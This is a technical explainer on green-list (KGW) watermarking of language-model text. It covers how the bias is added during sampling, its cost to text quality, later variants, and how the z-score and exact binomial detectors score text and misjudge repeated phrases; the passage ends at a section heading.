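# Green-list watermarking of language model text: how the z-score detector works and why edits weaken it

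## Background: how a model picks words and how a statistical test decides

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in the text it generates. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program with the secret key can test for it. The green-list watermark is one of the simplest designs. At each step, the model is made more likely to pick a word from a pseudorandom "green" part of its vocabulary. A detector later counts the green words and checks whether there are more than expected by chance. The z-score measures how far the count is above the chance level. Editing the text lowers this score.

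Six researchers at the University of Maryland presented the method in January 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). They wanted a mark that a third party could detect with little computation and without access to the model, in passages as short as 25 words or word pieces. Other researchers usually call the method KGW, after the first three authors, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Wen. KGW adds its mark while the model is choosing words. Earlier text watermarks mostly altered a finished text, for instance by swapping synonyms or rearranging the grammar, and typically carried only one or two bits of information per sentence, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025).

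The uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind for watermarking included spotting automated propaganda and fake news, catching cheating on school assignments, and keeping machine-written text out of the data that trains later models. The European Union's AI Act has since added a legal reason by requiring providers to mark generated content, including text, in a machine-readable form. The European Commission says this requirement applies from 2 August 2026.

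A watermark detector looks for a keyed pattern that the model left in the text, while style classifiers such as Pangram look for phrasing common in AI text. Style classifiers need no cooperation from the company that runs the model, but people can have the same habits of phrasing. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that a person is much more likely to write like a model by accident than to reproduce a keyed pattern by accident. However, a watermark test can detect only text from a model that used that watermark, and only someone with the key can run it.

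### From logits to a sampled token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The set of all the tokens a model can use is its vocabulary, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. To add one token to a text, the model first computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, based on everything that stands before. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

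p(k) = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Take the prompt "The weather today was cold and…", which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Suppose that the vocabulary had only four tokens, with these invented logits:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.456 |
| overcast | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.373 |
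| windy | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.168 |
| sugary | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. "Grey" has a logit one higher than "windy", which makes it 2.72 times as likely, and adding the same amount to all four logits would not change that. Adding an amount to only some of the logits does change the probabilities, and KGW adds one to the logits of the green tokens.

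In ordinary sampling, the computer picks the next token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.456 gives "grey", from there to 0.829 gives "overcast", from there to 0.997 gives "windy", and anything higher gives "sugary". The computer adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the most likely token, here "grey". Many systems also have a temperature setting, which divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "grey" from 0.456 to 0.554 and make the output more predictable.

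### Entropy: how much choice there is

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The weather prompt has high entropy because at least three continuations are reasonable. Anthropic's example of low entropy is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where "Mathematica" is the only right answer. If a model gave that token a logit of 9 and the next three candidates logits of 2, 1 and 0, "Mathematica" would have a probability of 0.9986. Entropy is usually measured in bits. The four weather tokens have about 1.5 bits, out of a maximum of 2 when all four are equally likely, and the Principia example has about 0.02.

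A watermark needs places in the text where the model has more than one plausible next token. Suppose a rule doubles the odds of one token at each prompt. Doubling the odds of "overcast" raises its probability from 0.37 to 0.54, a shift that can be detected over many such choices without making the text worse for the reader. Doubling the odds of the second most likely token after "Principia" raises its probability from about 0.0009 to 0.0018, so the model still picks "Mathematica" practically every time.

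Forcing the model to choose a green word where only one word fits would damage the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", after which a model that had to avoid "Obama" would write something strange. They also point out that people and models complete low-entropy text in the same way, a difficulty that no watermark design can remove. Almost everyone continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and a standard line of code looks the same whoever types it. Code, formulas, quotations and lists of facts therefore tend to carry less watermark per token than loose prose does. Human text that a model has only proofread also tends to carry less, because the model chose only the few words it corrected.

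### Testing a coin

Deciding whether a text is watermarked is the same kind of problem as deciding whether a coin is biased after it lands heads 60 times in 100 flips.

A hypothesis test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening, which here means that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 60 or more heads in 100 flips, it is 0.028. If a thousand people each flipped a fair coin 100 times, about 28 of them would get 60 or more heads by chance, and anyone who treated that result as proof of cheating would accuse them wrongly.

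Six hundred heads in 1,000 flips is the same proportion, yet it is overwhelming evidence. A fair coin gives n/2 heads on average in n flips, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure from that average) of half the square root of n. For 100 flips that is 5 heads, and for 1,000 flips it is only 15.8. The z-score is the number of heads above the average, divided by the standard deviation:

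| Flips | Heads | Expected | Standard deviation | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 65 | 50 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 15.8 | 6.3 | about 0.0000000001 |

If a coin is biased toward heads, the expected surplus of heads grows in proportion to the number of flips, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so even a small bias becomes visible in a long enough series. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an average z-score of 0.2 times the square root of the number of flips, which is 2 at 100 flips, 4 at 400 and 6.3 at 1,000.

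The tester fixes a threshold in advance and declares the coin biased if the z-score exceeds it. The false positive rate is the share of fair coins that this rule wrongly declares biased. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4 as their standard example, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.00003, or roughly one in 30,000. Exceeding that threshold takes at least 71 heads in 100 flips, or 564 in 1,000.

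A test with a strict threshold rarely flags a fair coin, but it also misses more biased ones. Power is the share of biased coins that the test catches. At a threshold of 4, the power against a coin with a 60% chance of heads is only about 1.5% after 100 flips, because the coin seldom reaches the 71 heads required. After 1,000 flips, the power is about 99%. Tokens play the role of flips in text, so a watermark in a very short passage is nearly impossible to detect. The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content calls for marking only in text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

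Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen biased coin scores higher than a randomly chosen fair one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it can make a detector look more reliable than it is at a strict threshold. After 100 flips, the 60% coin has an AUC of about 0.92, but its score reaches a threshold of 4 only 1.5% of the time. Anyone who has to act on single verdicts, such as a teacher or an editor, needs the power at a stated false positive rate.

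### What the test can establish about a text

For a watermark, the null hypothesis is that the writer, human or machine, did not use the secret rule. Rejecting it is evidence that a model with that particular key helped produce the text, though the model may have only translated or heavily edited what a person wrote. Failing to reject it proves very little, because the text could come from a person or another company's model, or it could be watermarked but too short or too heavily edited for the test to detect. The p-value is not the probability that a person wrote the text, because that probability also depends on how common watermarked text is among the documents tested.

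The coin comparison is imperfect because coin flips are independent, whereas phrases in a text recur, and each repeat gets the same score as the first occurrence. A detector that counted every repeat would in effect count one flip several times. Fernandez and colleagues warn that the resulting p-values can be wrong even for text with no watermark.

### Who watermarks text in late 2026

Three of the largest providers now watermark text. Google DeepMind says its SynthID watermark covers text from the Gemini app and website, and a reply on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, says it also covers text that other companies' software gets from Gemini. Anthropic marks the output of its current Claude models worldwide and lists those models in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI set out its plans on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach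 to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that business customers could turn the watermark on immediately and that ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry it within weeks.

None of these is a plain green list. Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses keyed random values to choose one in a knockout tournament. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) classes it as "distortion-free", meaning that, averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. KGW directly raises the probability of green tokens, which strengthens the signal but reduces quality somewhat. OpenAI's textGrain, which splits the vocabulary into keyed blocks, is somewhere between the two. *textGrain watermarking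 is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes it as combining the randomness of green lists with the unbiasedness of a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022.

Detection rates measured on KGW therefore do not carry over to Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. But the detectors share a basic procedure: they recompute the keyed values from the text and test whether the tokens agree with them more often than expected by chance. In KGW each value is either green or red, so the calculation is almost the same as for coin flips.

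## Embedding the watermark during generation

KGW uses a short program that runs after the model computes its logits and before a token is sampled. The program divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and makes green tokens more likely to be chosen. The model needs no retraining. Most versions make a new split for every token, so a word that is green in one place may be red a line later.

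The split must look random, yet the detector must be able to rebuild it from the text alone. A keyed pseudorandom function meets both requirements. It takes a secret key and the few tokens before the current position, and returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest standard cryptographic components for this, such as the cipher AES or the hash function SHA3. The number seeds a random number generator that shuffles the vocabulary, and anyone who has the seed can repeat the shuffle. An operator can keep the key secret and answer detection requests through an online service, or publish the rule so that anyone can run the detector.

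### The hard rule: banning red tokens

In the simplest version, the program hashes the previous token before generating each new one and uses the result to split the vocabulary into equal green and red halves. The model can sample only from the green half, so it never writes a red token. A writer who does not know the rule picks a red token about half the time, and has a one in 65,536 chance of avoiding red tokens 16 times in a row.

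Banning red tokens fails wherever only one token fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack". For half of all possible keys, "Obama" is red in that position. The split after "Barack" depends only on the key and that word, so a model using one of those keys could never write "Barack Obama". Longer fixed phrases are more likely to be blocked. If each word of "jumps over the lazy dog" is one token, all five are green for only one key in 32.

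### The soft rule: favouring green tokens

The "soft" rule, which is what people normally mean by KGW, leaves every token available and raises the logits of the green ones. To produce one token:

1. The model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The program feeds the secret key and the preceding h tokens into the pseudorandom function and obtains a seed.
3. A random number generator with that seed shuffles the vocabulary. The first part of the shuffled list, a share gamma of all tokens, becomes the green list, and the rest becomes the red list.
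4. The program adds the bias delta to the logit of every green token.
5. Softmax turns the adjusted logits into probabilities, and the computer samples the next token from them.

Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and…" the words "overcast" and "windy" fall on the green list, and "grey" and "sugary" on the red list. With a delta of 2, the logit of "overcast" rises from 1.8 to 3.8 and that of "windy" from 1.0 to 3.0:

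| Token | List | No watermark | Soft rule, delta 2 | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | red | 0.456 | 0.102 | 0 |
| overcast | green | 0.373 | 0.619 | 0.690 |
| windy | green | 0.168 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| sugary | red | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0 |

The most likely word has changed from "grey" to "overcast", and either would read naturally. "Grey" is still chosen about one time in ten. "Overcast" remains 2.2 times as likely as "windy" because both logits rose by the same amount. The watermark doesn't change the relative probabilities of words on the same list. Words that fit poorly stay rare even when they are green. If "sugary" had taken the place of "overcast" on the green list, its probability would have reached only about 1%.

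Under greedy decoding, the bias changes the output only where the highest-scoring token is red and a green token's logit is within delta of it. The logit of the green token "overcast" is 0.2 below that of the red token "grey", so the bias makes "overcast" the output. In the earlier Principia example, the runner-up is 7 below "Mathematica", so a bias of 2 doesn't change the output.

### How likely a green token becomes

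The effect of the bias depends on how much probability the green tokens held between them beforehand. Call that probability g. Adding delta to a logit multiplies exp(logit), the token's weight in the softmax, by alpha = exp(delta), because exp(logit + delta) = exp(logit) × exp(delta). The combined share of the green tokens therefore grows from g to alpha × g, while the red tokens keep 1 − g. Dividing by the new total gives the new chance of a green token:

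P(green) = alpha g / (alpha g + 1 − g) = alpha g / (1 + (alpha − 1) g)

In other words, the bias multiplies the odds of green by alpha. Gu, Du and Grundy (2026), in *SSG*, build their measure of watermark strength at a single token on this formula. A delta of 2 means an alpha of 7.39, with these results:

| g before the bias | Chance of green after it | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
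| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

In the weather example, g was 0.54 and rose to 0.90.

When one token is nearly certain, the position matches the top or bottom row, depending on that token's colour. If the token has a probability of 0.99, g is at least 0.99 when it is green and at most 0.01 when it is red. With a gamma of 0.5, each case occurs half the time, and the watermark raises the average chance of a green token from 0.50 to about 0.53. When the probability is split evenly between the lists, the watermark raises that chance from 0.50 to 0.88, so the near-certain position yields less than a tenth as many extra green tokens. For "Mathematica", which has a probability of 0.9986, the average rises only to about 0.505.

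The same arithmetic applies when the soft rule is used to choose the word after "Barack". Suppose "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 and is red, and every alternative is green. The model still writes "Obama" 93% of the time, but it writes something else 7% of the time, up from 1% without the watermark. An unlikely word rarely matters in loose prose, but it can matter in a computer program.

### What determines the green list

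In their first experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues seeded each green list with only the previous token. The same group's follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), calls this scheme LeftHash and compares it with schemes that use wider contexts.

With a context width of 4, the program has to turn four tokens into one seed. The additive method sums the tokens' ID numbers before hashing, so replacing any one of the four changes the seed, but reordering them does not. The skip method hashes only the token furthest back. The minimum method hashes each of the four tokens separately with the key and keeps the smallest result. Each token is equally likely to supply that result, so replacing one usually leaves the seed unchanged. This reduces the effect of edits, since with a wider context one changed token can otherwise alter the lists at several later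 positions.

LeftHash colours the whole vocabulary with one seed per position, whereas SelfHash adds the candidate token to the context in the hash input, so each candidate gets its own seed. The program shuffles the vocabulary with that seed and treats the candidate as green if it lands in the green part of the resulting list. Because each candidate needs a full shuffle, Kirchenbauer and colleagues test only the 40 tokens with the highest logits. They leave the rest without a bias, since adding delta to a very unlikely token would seldom make a difference. Their standard version combines SelfHash with a context width of 4 and the minimum method. Operators do not have to write this code themselves, as an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* switches on a green-list watermark with two settings, a bias of 2.5 and the seeding scheme "selfhash".

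The other extreme is a context width of 0. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheme called Unigram, which splits the vocabulary once, from the key alone, and favours the same green list at every position of every text. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because changing a token's neighbours cannot change its colour. Its drawback is a constant bias in the model's choice of words. If "overcast" is on the fixed red list, it becomes rarer in everything the model writes, whereas under LeftHash it is green after some words and red after others, which largely evens out over many texts. In general, a wider context also makes the lists harder for an outsider to infer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing a fixed list from time to time.

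### The cost to text quality

Researchers usually measure the watermark's damage to text quality with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a reference model to predict. A perplexity of 5 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as draws from five equally likely options.

The bias reduces text quality mainly at intermediate entropy. It hardly affects a near-certain token such as "Mathematica", and when all tokens are equally likely, favouring a random half of them still gives each token the same chance, averaged over the possible lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove that, averaged over random lists, the expected logarithm of perplexity at a position is at most 1 + (alpha − 1) gamma times its original value. For a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, that factor is 4.2, which is too loose to help anyone choose settings. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any single green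 list, no token becomes more than alpha times or less than 1/alpha times as likely as before.

Measured costs are much lower at moderate settings. Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, had the model Qwen3-8B continue 500 snippets of web text at each setting, with LeftHash, and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B to compute the perplexity. Text without a watermark came out at about 5.4. The watermark added:

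| Delta | Added perplexity, gamma 0.25 | Added perplexity, gamma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 6.91 | 4.01 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 6.63 |

With a gamma of 0.25, a delta of 5 more than doubles the perplexity. A delta of 10 multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 22,000, which is nearly equivalent to the hard rule.

Beam search reduces the watermark's harm to text quality. It extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the one with the highest overall score, so it can find phrasing in which green tokens fit naturally. With eight beams, Kirchenbauer and colleagues strengthened the watermark with hardly any rise in perplexity. At a gamma of 0.25 and a delta of 2, the average z-score passed 5 after 35 tokens.

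Low perplexity does not guarantee good text, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Ceppi and Sanchez ran SelfHash at a delta of 10, the original hash function gave lower perplexity than a replacement, but its text was more repetitive, scoring 0.40 for diversity against 0.62 with the replacement and 0.70 without a watermark. They trace the difference to regularities in the original hash function, which pushed the model toward the same token patterns. A narrow context has a similar effect, since it favours the same word pairs every time. In the follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that text became less varied as they strengthened LeftHash with a context width of 1, and that a wider context fixed this.

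Human readers notice a strong watermark more than a moderate one. Zhao and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 watermarked and 100 unwatermarked passages from 1 to 5, using a fixed green list, a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2. The watermarked passages averaged 3.665 and the unwatermarked ones 3.660. In the follow-up on KGW, annotators compared pairs of answers at a gamma of 0.25 and a delta of 4, and preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 ratings (62%). If the ratings were independent and annotators had no preference, the probability of at least 109 ratings favoring the unwatermarked answer would be 0.0013. The two studies used different models and questions, so the larger delta may not account for the whole difference in results.

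Watermarking barely affects the accuracy of short factual answers, but the watermark is also hard to detect in them. Llama-2-7B-chat correctly answered 52.3% of 1,000 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA without a watermark, 51.7% with LeftHash and 52.4% with SelfHash. The watermarked answers had average z-scores of only 0.47 with LeftHash and 0.98 with SelfHash, far too low for detection.

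The watermark damages code more easily. Gu and colleagues tested KGW with a context width of 1, a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2 on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python exercises. The share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved at the first attempt fell from 31.8% to 26.2% on HumanEval and from 42.3% to 38.4% on MBPP. LLaMA-3-8B's share fell from 34.1% to 27.4% on HumanEval and from 56.3% to 51.9% on MBPP. On school mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B's score fell from 27.3% to 21.7% and LLaMA-3-8B's from 38.6% to 37.1%, but the test used only about 130 problems, so each drop represents only a few answers. The "Obama" calculation suggests why the watermark harms code. Raising the chance of a wrong token from 1% to 7% adds very few green tokens to the count, but a program may need every token to be right.

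### Changing how the vocabulary splits

Shuffling a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens before every new token is slow, and SelfHash needs 40 shuffles each time. In a benchmark by Ceppi and Sanchez, a batch of 16 requests took almost ten times as long with SelfHash as without a watermark. They replace the shuffle with an independent random draw for each token in the vocabulary. A generator computes a value between 0 and 1 from the seed and the token's identification number, and the token is green if that value is below gamma. The generator can compute each token's value without computing the others, so a graphics processor can colour the whole vocabulary in a single operation.

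The green list then no longer has an exact size, but this has little effect. With Qwen3-8B's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a gamma of 0.5, the list averages 75,968 tokens with a standard deviation of about 195, or 0.13% of the vocabulary. Ceppi and Sanchez prove that a token in unwatermarked text is still green with probability gamma and that the variance is unchanged, so the detector can use the same formula. At a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, watermarked text had an average z-score of 5.80 with shuffling and 5.92 with coin flips, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new method adds less than 1% to generation time, even when it applies SelfHash to the entire vocabulary instead of 40 candidates.

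Coin flips make KGW faster, but it remains just as weak on predictable text, partly because the random split often puts all the plausible tokens on the same list. With two plausible tokens this happens half the time, and with three, a quarter of the time. The bias then raises the logits of all of them or none, so it doesn't favour any of them over the others. Gu and colleagues prevent this in SSG (Sort-then-Split by Groups) by sorting the tokens by logit and pairing neighbours, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. A keyed coin flip for each pair makes one member green and the other red, so "grey" and "overcast" would always land on opposite lists. They recommend pairing only the top two or four tokens and splitting the rest at random, because further sorting slows generation and brings little benefit.

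Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and delta is 2. If a random split puts them on different lists, the chance of generating a green token is 0.88. If both land on the same list, the next token is certain to be green or certain to be red, whatever the bias. Averaged over random splits, the chance of green is 0.69. SSG always separates the two tokens, which keeps the chance at 0.88. It cannot do much for "Obama", because one token with a probability of 0.99 outweighs all the tokens on the other list.

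With KGW's ordinary green count and a false positive rate of 1%, SSG raised the power on MBPP from 37.8% to 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and on the mathematics problems from 41.7% to 90.9% for DeepSeekMath-7B. It made almost no difference for LLaMA-3-8B on HumanEval (14.0% against 13.4%). SSG and KGW increase logits by the same average amount across the vocabulary, and Gu and colleagues argue from this that SSG preserves text quality as well as KGW does. The equal average doesn't establish that, because in the two-token example SSG shifts the probabilities every time, while a random split leaves them alone half the time. In their measurements on web text from LLaMA-3-8B, however, SSG increased perplexity less than KGW did, from 2.65 without a watermark to 2.80, compared with 3.01 for KGW.

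*WaterMod* (Park, Park et al., 2025) also ranks the tokens by probability, but gives even ranks one colour and odd ranks the other. When the model gives one token a high probability, the rule nearly always makes that token's group green. This protects fluency, but people also tend to write the most predictable word at such positions, so their text is likely to contain more than the 50% of green tokens that the detector's formula assumes. An operator would therefore need to set the threshold from samples of unwatermarked text.

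One of KGW's main advantages is that its detector does not need the model. SSG and WaterMod lack this advantage because rebuilding their lists requires the model's ranking of the tokens at every position. Their detectors therefore have to run the model over the text, ideally with the original prompt in front. Since the original prompt will often be unavailable, Gu and colleagues repeated their tests with a generic one. The power of SSG on the mathematics problems with DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 90.9% to 81.8%, still almost twice that of KGW. On HumanEval with LLaMA-3-8B, it fell to 6.7%, half of what KGW achieved without any prompt.

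## Scoring a text and setting the threshold

The standard KGW detector uses the text, the secret key and a few settings. It recreates the green lists used during generation without running the language model.

### Counting the green tokens

To score a text:

1. The program splits the text into tokens with the same tokenizer that the model used.
2. At each position, it rebuilds the green list from the secret key and the preceding h tokens.
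3. It marks the token at that position green if the token is on the list, and red otherwise.
4. It counts the green tokens (G) and all the scored tokens (T), computes the z-score and declares the text watermarked if the score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the model wrote "cold and overcast" under LeftHash. The detector hashes "and" with the key, gets the same seed as the generating program, rebuilds the green list, and finds "overcast" on it. The detector doesn't need the model's probabilities, because they influenced the choice of word but not the lists.

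The detector doesn't need the prompt either. Only the first h tokens of an answer have green lists that depend on the end of the prompt, so a detector that has just the answer leaves those tokens out of the score. It does the same with the first h tokens of any excerpt, which is four tokens when the context width h is 4.

The z-score calculation does not use the bias delta, because it measures how far a text's green-token count is from the count expected in unwatermarked text. A larger delta gives watermarked text a higher score, but an operator can change delta between requests without changing the detector. The detector must use the same key, tokenizer, context width, hashing scheme and gamma as the generator. With the wrong key, the colours are effectively random and watermarked text scores like unwatermarked text.

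Running the detector takes little computation. Even SelfHash needs only one shuffle per token during detection, since the detector has to colour only the token that is in the text. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that KGW's detector took 0.3 seconds for one text and 92 seconds for 1,000 on a single graphics card. Another scheme's detector, which has to run the language model, took 3.4 and 412 seconds.

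### Computing the z-score

A writer who does not know the lists hits a green token with probability gamma at each position. In T tokens, such a writer produces gamma × T green ones on average. Each position adds gamma(1 − gamma) to the variance, so the standard deviation of the count is the square root of T gamma(1 − gamma). As with the coin, the z-score is the surplus divided by the standard deviation:

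z = (G − gamma T) / sqrt(T gamma (1 − gamma))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the model OPT-6.7B continues a paragraph about the properties a watermark should have. The watermark uses a gamma of 0.25 and a delta of 2. The watermarked continuation has 36 tokens, of which 9 would be expected to be green by chance, with a standard deviation of sqrt(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 2.60. In fact 28 are green, so the z-score is (28 − 9) / 2.60 = 7.31. The continuation without a watermark has 56 tokens, of which 15 are green and 14 would be expected by chance, giving a z-score of 0.31.

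For the watermarked text, the paper reports a z-score of 7.4, slightly more than the formula gives. Leaving out the first token because it has no predecessor does not explain the difference, since 28 green tokens out of 35 would score 7.51. The difference does not change the verdict. The reported p-value has a larger error. It is 6 in 100 trillion, but the exact probability of at least 28 green tokens out of 36 is about 4.6 in 100 billion, some 770 times higher. Both values are small enough to rule out chance, but the normal distribution is clearly inaccurate for very small p-values.

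### Where the 3 in 100,000 comes from

The nominal false positive rate at a threshold of 4 comes from the normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities approximately follows this distribution, and about 3 in 100,000 of its values lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. The rate is 1.3 in 1,000 for a threshold of 3 and 3 in 10 million for a threshold of 5. These rates hold for a watermark detector only if the text is long enough, the colours of its tokens are independent and each token is green with probability gamma.

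The normal approximation fails first on short texts. If every token is green, the z-score is the square root of T(1 − gamma)/gamma. At a gamma of 0.25, six tokens are enough to exceed a threshold of 4. The expected number of green tokens is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.06, so the z-score is 4.24. But the probability that all six tokens are green by chance is 0.25 to the sixth power, or one in 4,096, which is nearly eight times the nominal false-positive rate.

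The exact rate for any length follows from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in T independent trials:

| Scored tokens | Green tokens needed, gamma 0.25 | False positives per 100,000 | Green tokens needed, gamma 0.5 | False positives per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 24 | not possible | 0 |
| 25 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 75 | 6.2 | 129 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 305 | 4.8 | 564 | 2.9 |

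With a gamma of 0.25, high counts are more common than the bell curve predicts, so a threshold of 4 still produces twice the nominal number of false positives at 200 tokens. With a gamma of 0.5, the distribution is symmetric and the same threshold is slightly stricter than necessary.

An exact test avoids the problem. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, calculate the p-value directly as the binomial probability of at least G green tokens among T:

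p = sum, for k from G to T, of C(T, k) × gamma^k × (1 − gamma)^(T − k)

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of T. Statistical software computes the sum in one step, as the regularized incomplete beta function with arguments gamma, G and T − G + 1. The operator then sets a threshold for p instead of z. To keep false positives below one in 100,000 in texts of 200 tokens with a gamma of 0.25, the detector has to find at least 78 green tokens, which corresponds to a z-score of 4.57. With the same gamma, a text needs at least nine tokens to meet that standard, even if all of them are green, so a six-token text never can.

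### Repeated phrases

An exact binomial test still treats the tokens as independent draws, so repeated phrases remain a problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that if "Obama" is green after "Barack", human-written text that repeats the name often enough may appear watermarked.

The effect can be large. Take a human-written text with 200 scored tokens, 20 of which are the dash that opens each line of a list. Under LeftHash, all 20 dashes have the same colour because the same line break precedes each one. With a gamma of 0.25, that colour is green for a quarter of all keys. For those keys, the text contains on average 15 more green tokens than the formula assumes, which adds 2.4 to the z-score. Chance variation in the other 180 tokens then raises the score above 4 for about 5% of those keys. The overall false positive rate is therefore about 1.3%, roughly 400 times the nominal rate.

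Fernandez and colleagues found an extreme case in an unwatermarked encyclopedia text about a genus of thrips, a kind of insect. The text had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because its tokens repeat so much.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested a remedy: score each distinct n-gram only once, where the n-gram consists of the token and the h tokens that determine its green list. The first "Barack Obama" is scored, and later ones are left out of both the green count and T. Skipping repeats can also make the detector more sensitive, because a repeated phrase is usually predictable and carries little watermark. Increasing h also reduces the problem, because longer sequences recur less often, but it means that edits weaken the watermark more.

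Fernandez and colleagues compared this rule with a stricter one that skips a token whenever its context has appeared before, even if the token itself is new. They prefer the first rule because it leaves more tokens to score. It also works with a context width of 0, where the stricter rule would score only the first token. A width of 0 still leaves fewer tokens to score than a larger width, because each distinct token counts just once. In their tests with chatbot answers, the detector scored about 100 tokens per text with a width of 0, compared with about 150 with a width of 1 or 4.

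Skipping repeats matters more in longer texts because common phrases recur in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the standard deviation in the formula grows only with the square root of the length. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* when scoring up to millions of tokens to test whether one model had been trained on another's watermarked output. They prove that the binomial test is valid in their setting if all the scored n-grams are different and none appears in the prompt. The prompt condition matters there because the prompts may be watermarked, whereas ordinary detection assumes they are not.

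### What happened on unwatermarked text

Earlier researchers had checked false positive rates on only about 500 texts at a time. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and scored each with ten different keys, using a gamma of 0.25. This gave a million results for every context width. The z-test flagged far more passages than it should have. Wider contexts brought the rate closer to the nominal one, but they estimated that the p-values would become reliable only at widths well above 8. Replacing the z-test with the exact test narrowed the gap. Also scoring each n-gram only once closed it at every width except 0, where the test still flagged slightly too many passages.

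Wu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on 500 unwatermarked texts of 260 tokens. They tested KGW's z-score against a statistic of their own, developed for a watermark called DiPmark:

| Nominal false positive rate | Expected out of 500 | Flagged by the z-test | Flagged by the DiPmark statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 56 | 13 |
| 5% | 25 | 34 | 10 |
| 1% | 5 | 12 | 4 |

The z-test flagged texts at above the nominal rate at all three levels, but only the result at 1% is hard to put down to chance. If the nominal rates were correct, 56 or more flagged texts would occur in about one such experiment in five, 34 or more in about one in 20, and 12 or more in about one in 200.

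Wu and colleagues blame the normal approximation, but repeated phrases are a likelier cause because the detection algorithm they describe scores every position, including repeats. The approximation can't be the main cause if half the vocabulary was green, as in their other detection tests. For 260 tokens and a gamma of 0.5, the exact binomial rates at these three thresholds are all within half a percentage point of the nominal rates.

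Their own statistic errs in the opposite direction because it uses a Chernoff bound, which gives an upper limit for the p-value. They illustrate the difference with a text that has 57 green tokens out of 100 at a gamma of 0.5. The z-test gives a p-value of about 0.08, the exact p-value is 0.097, and the bound gives 0.37. At a false positive rate of 10%, the z-test and an exact test would flag the text, but the bound would not. A bound this loose protects human authors but misses watermarked texts that an exact test would catch.

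### Lists of a fixed size, and lists that never change

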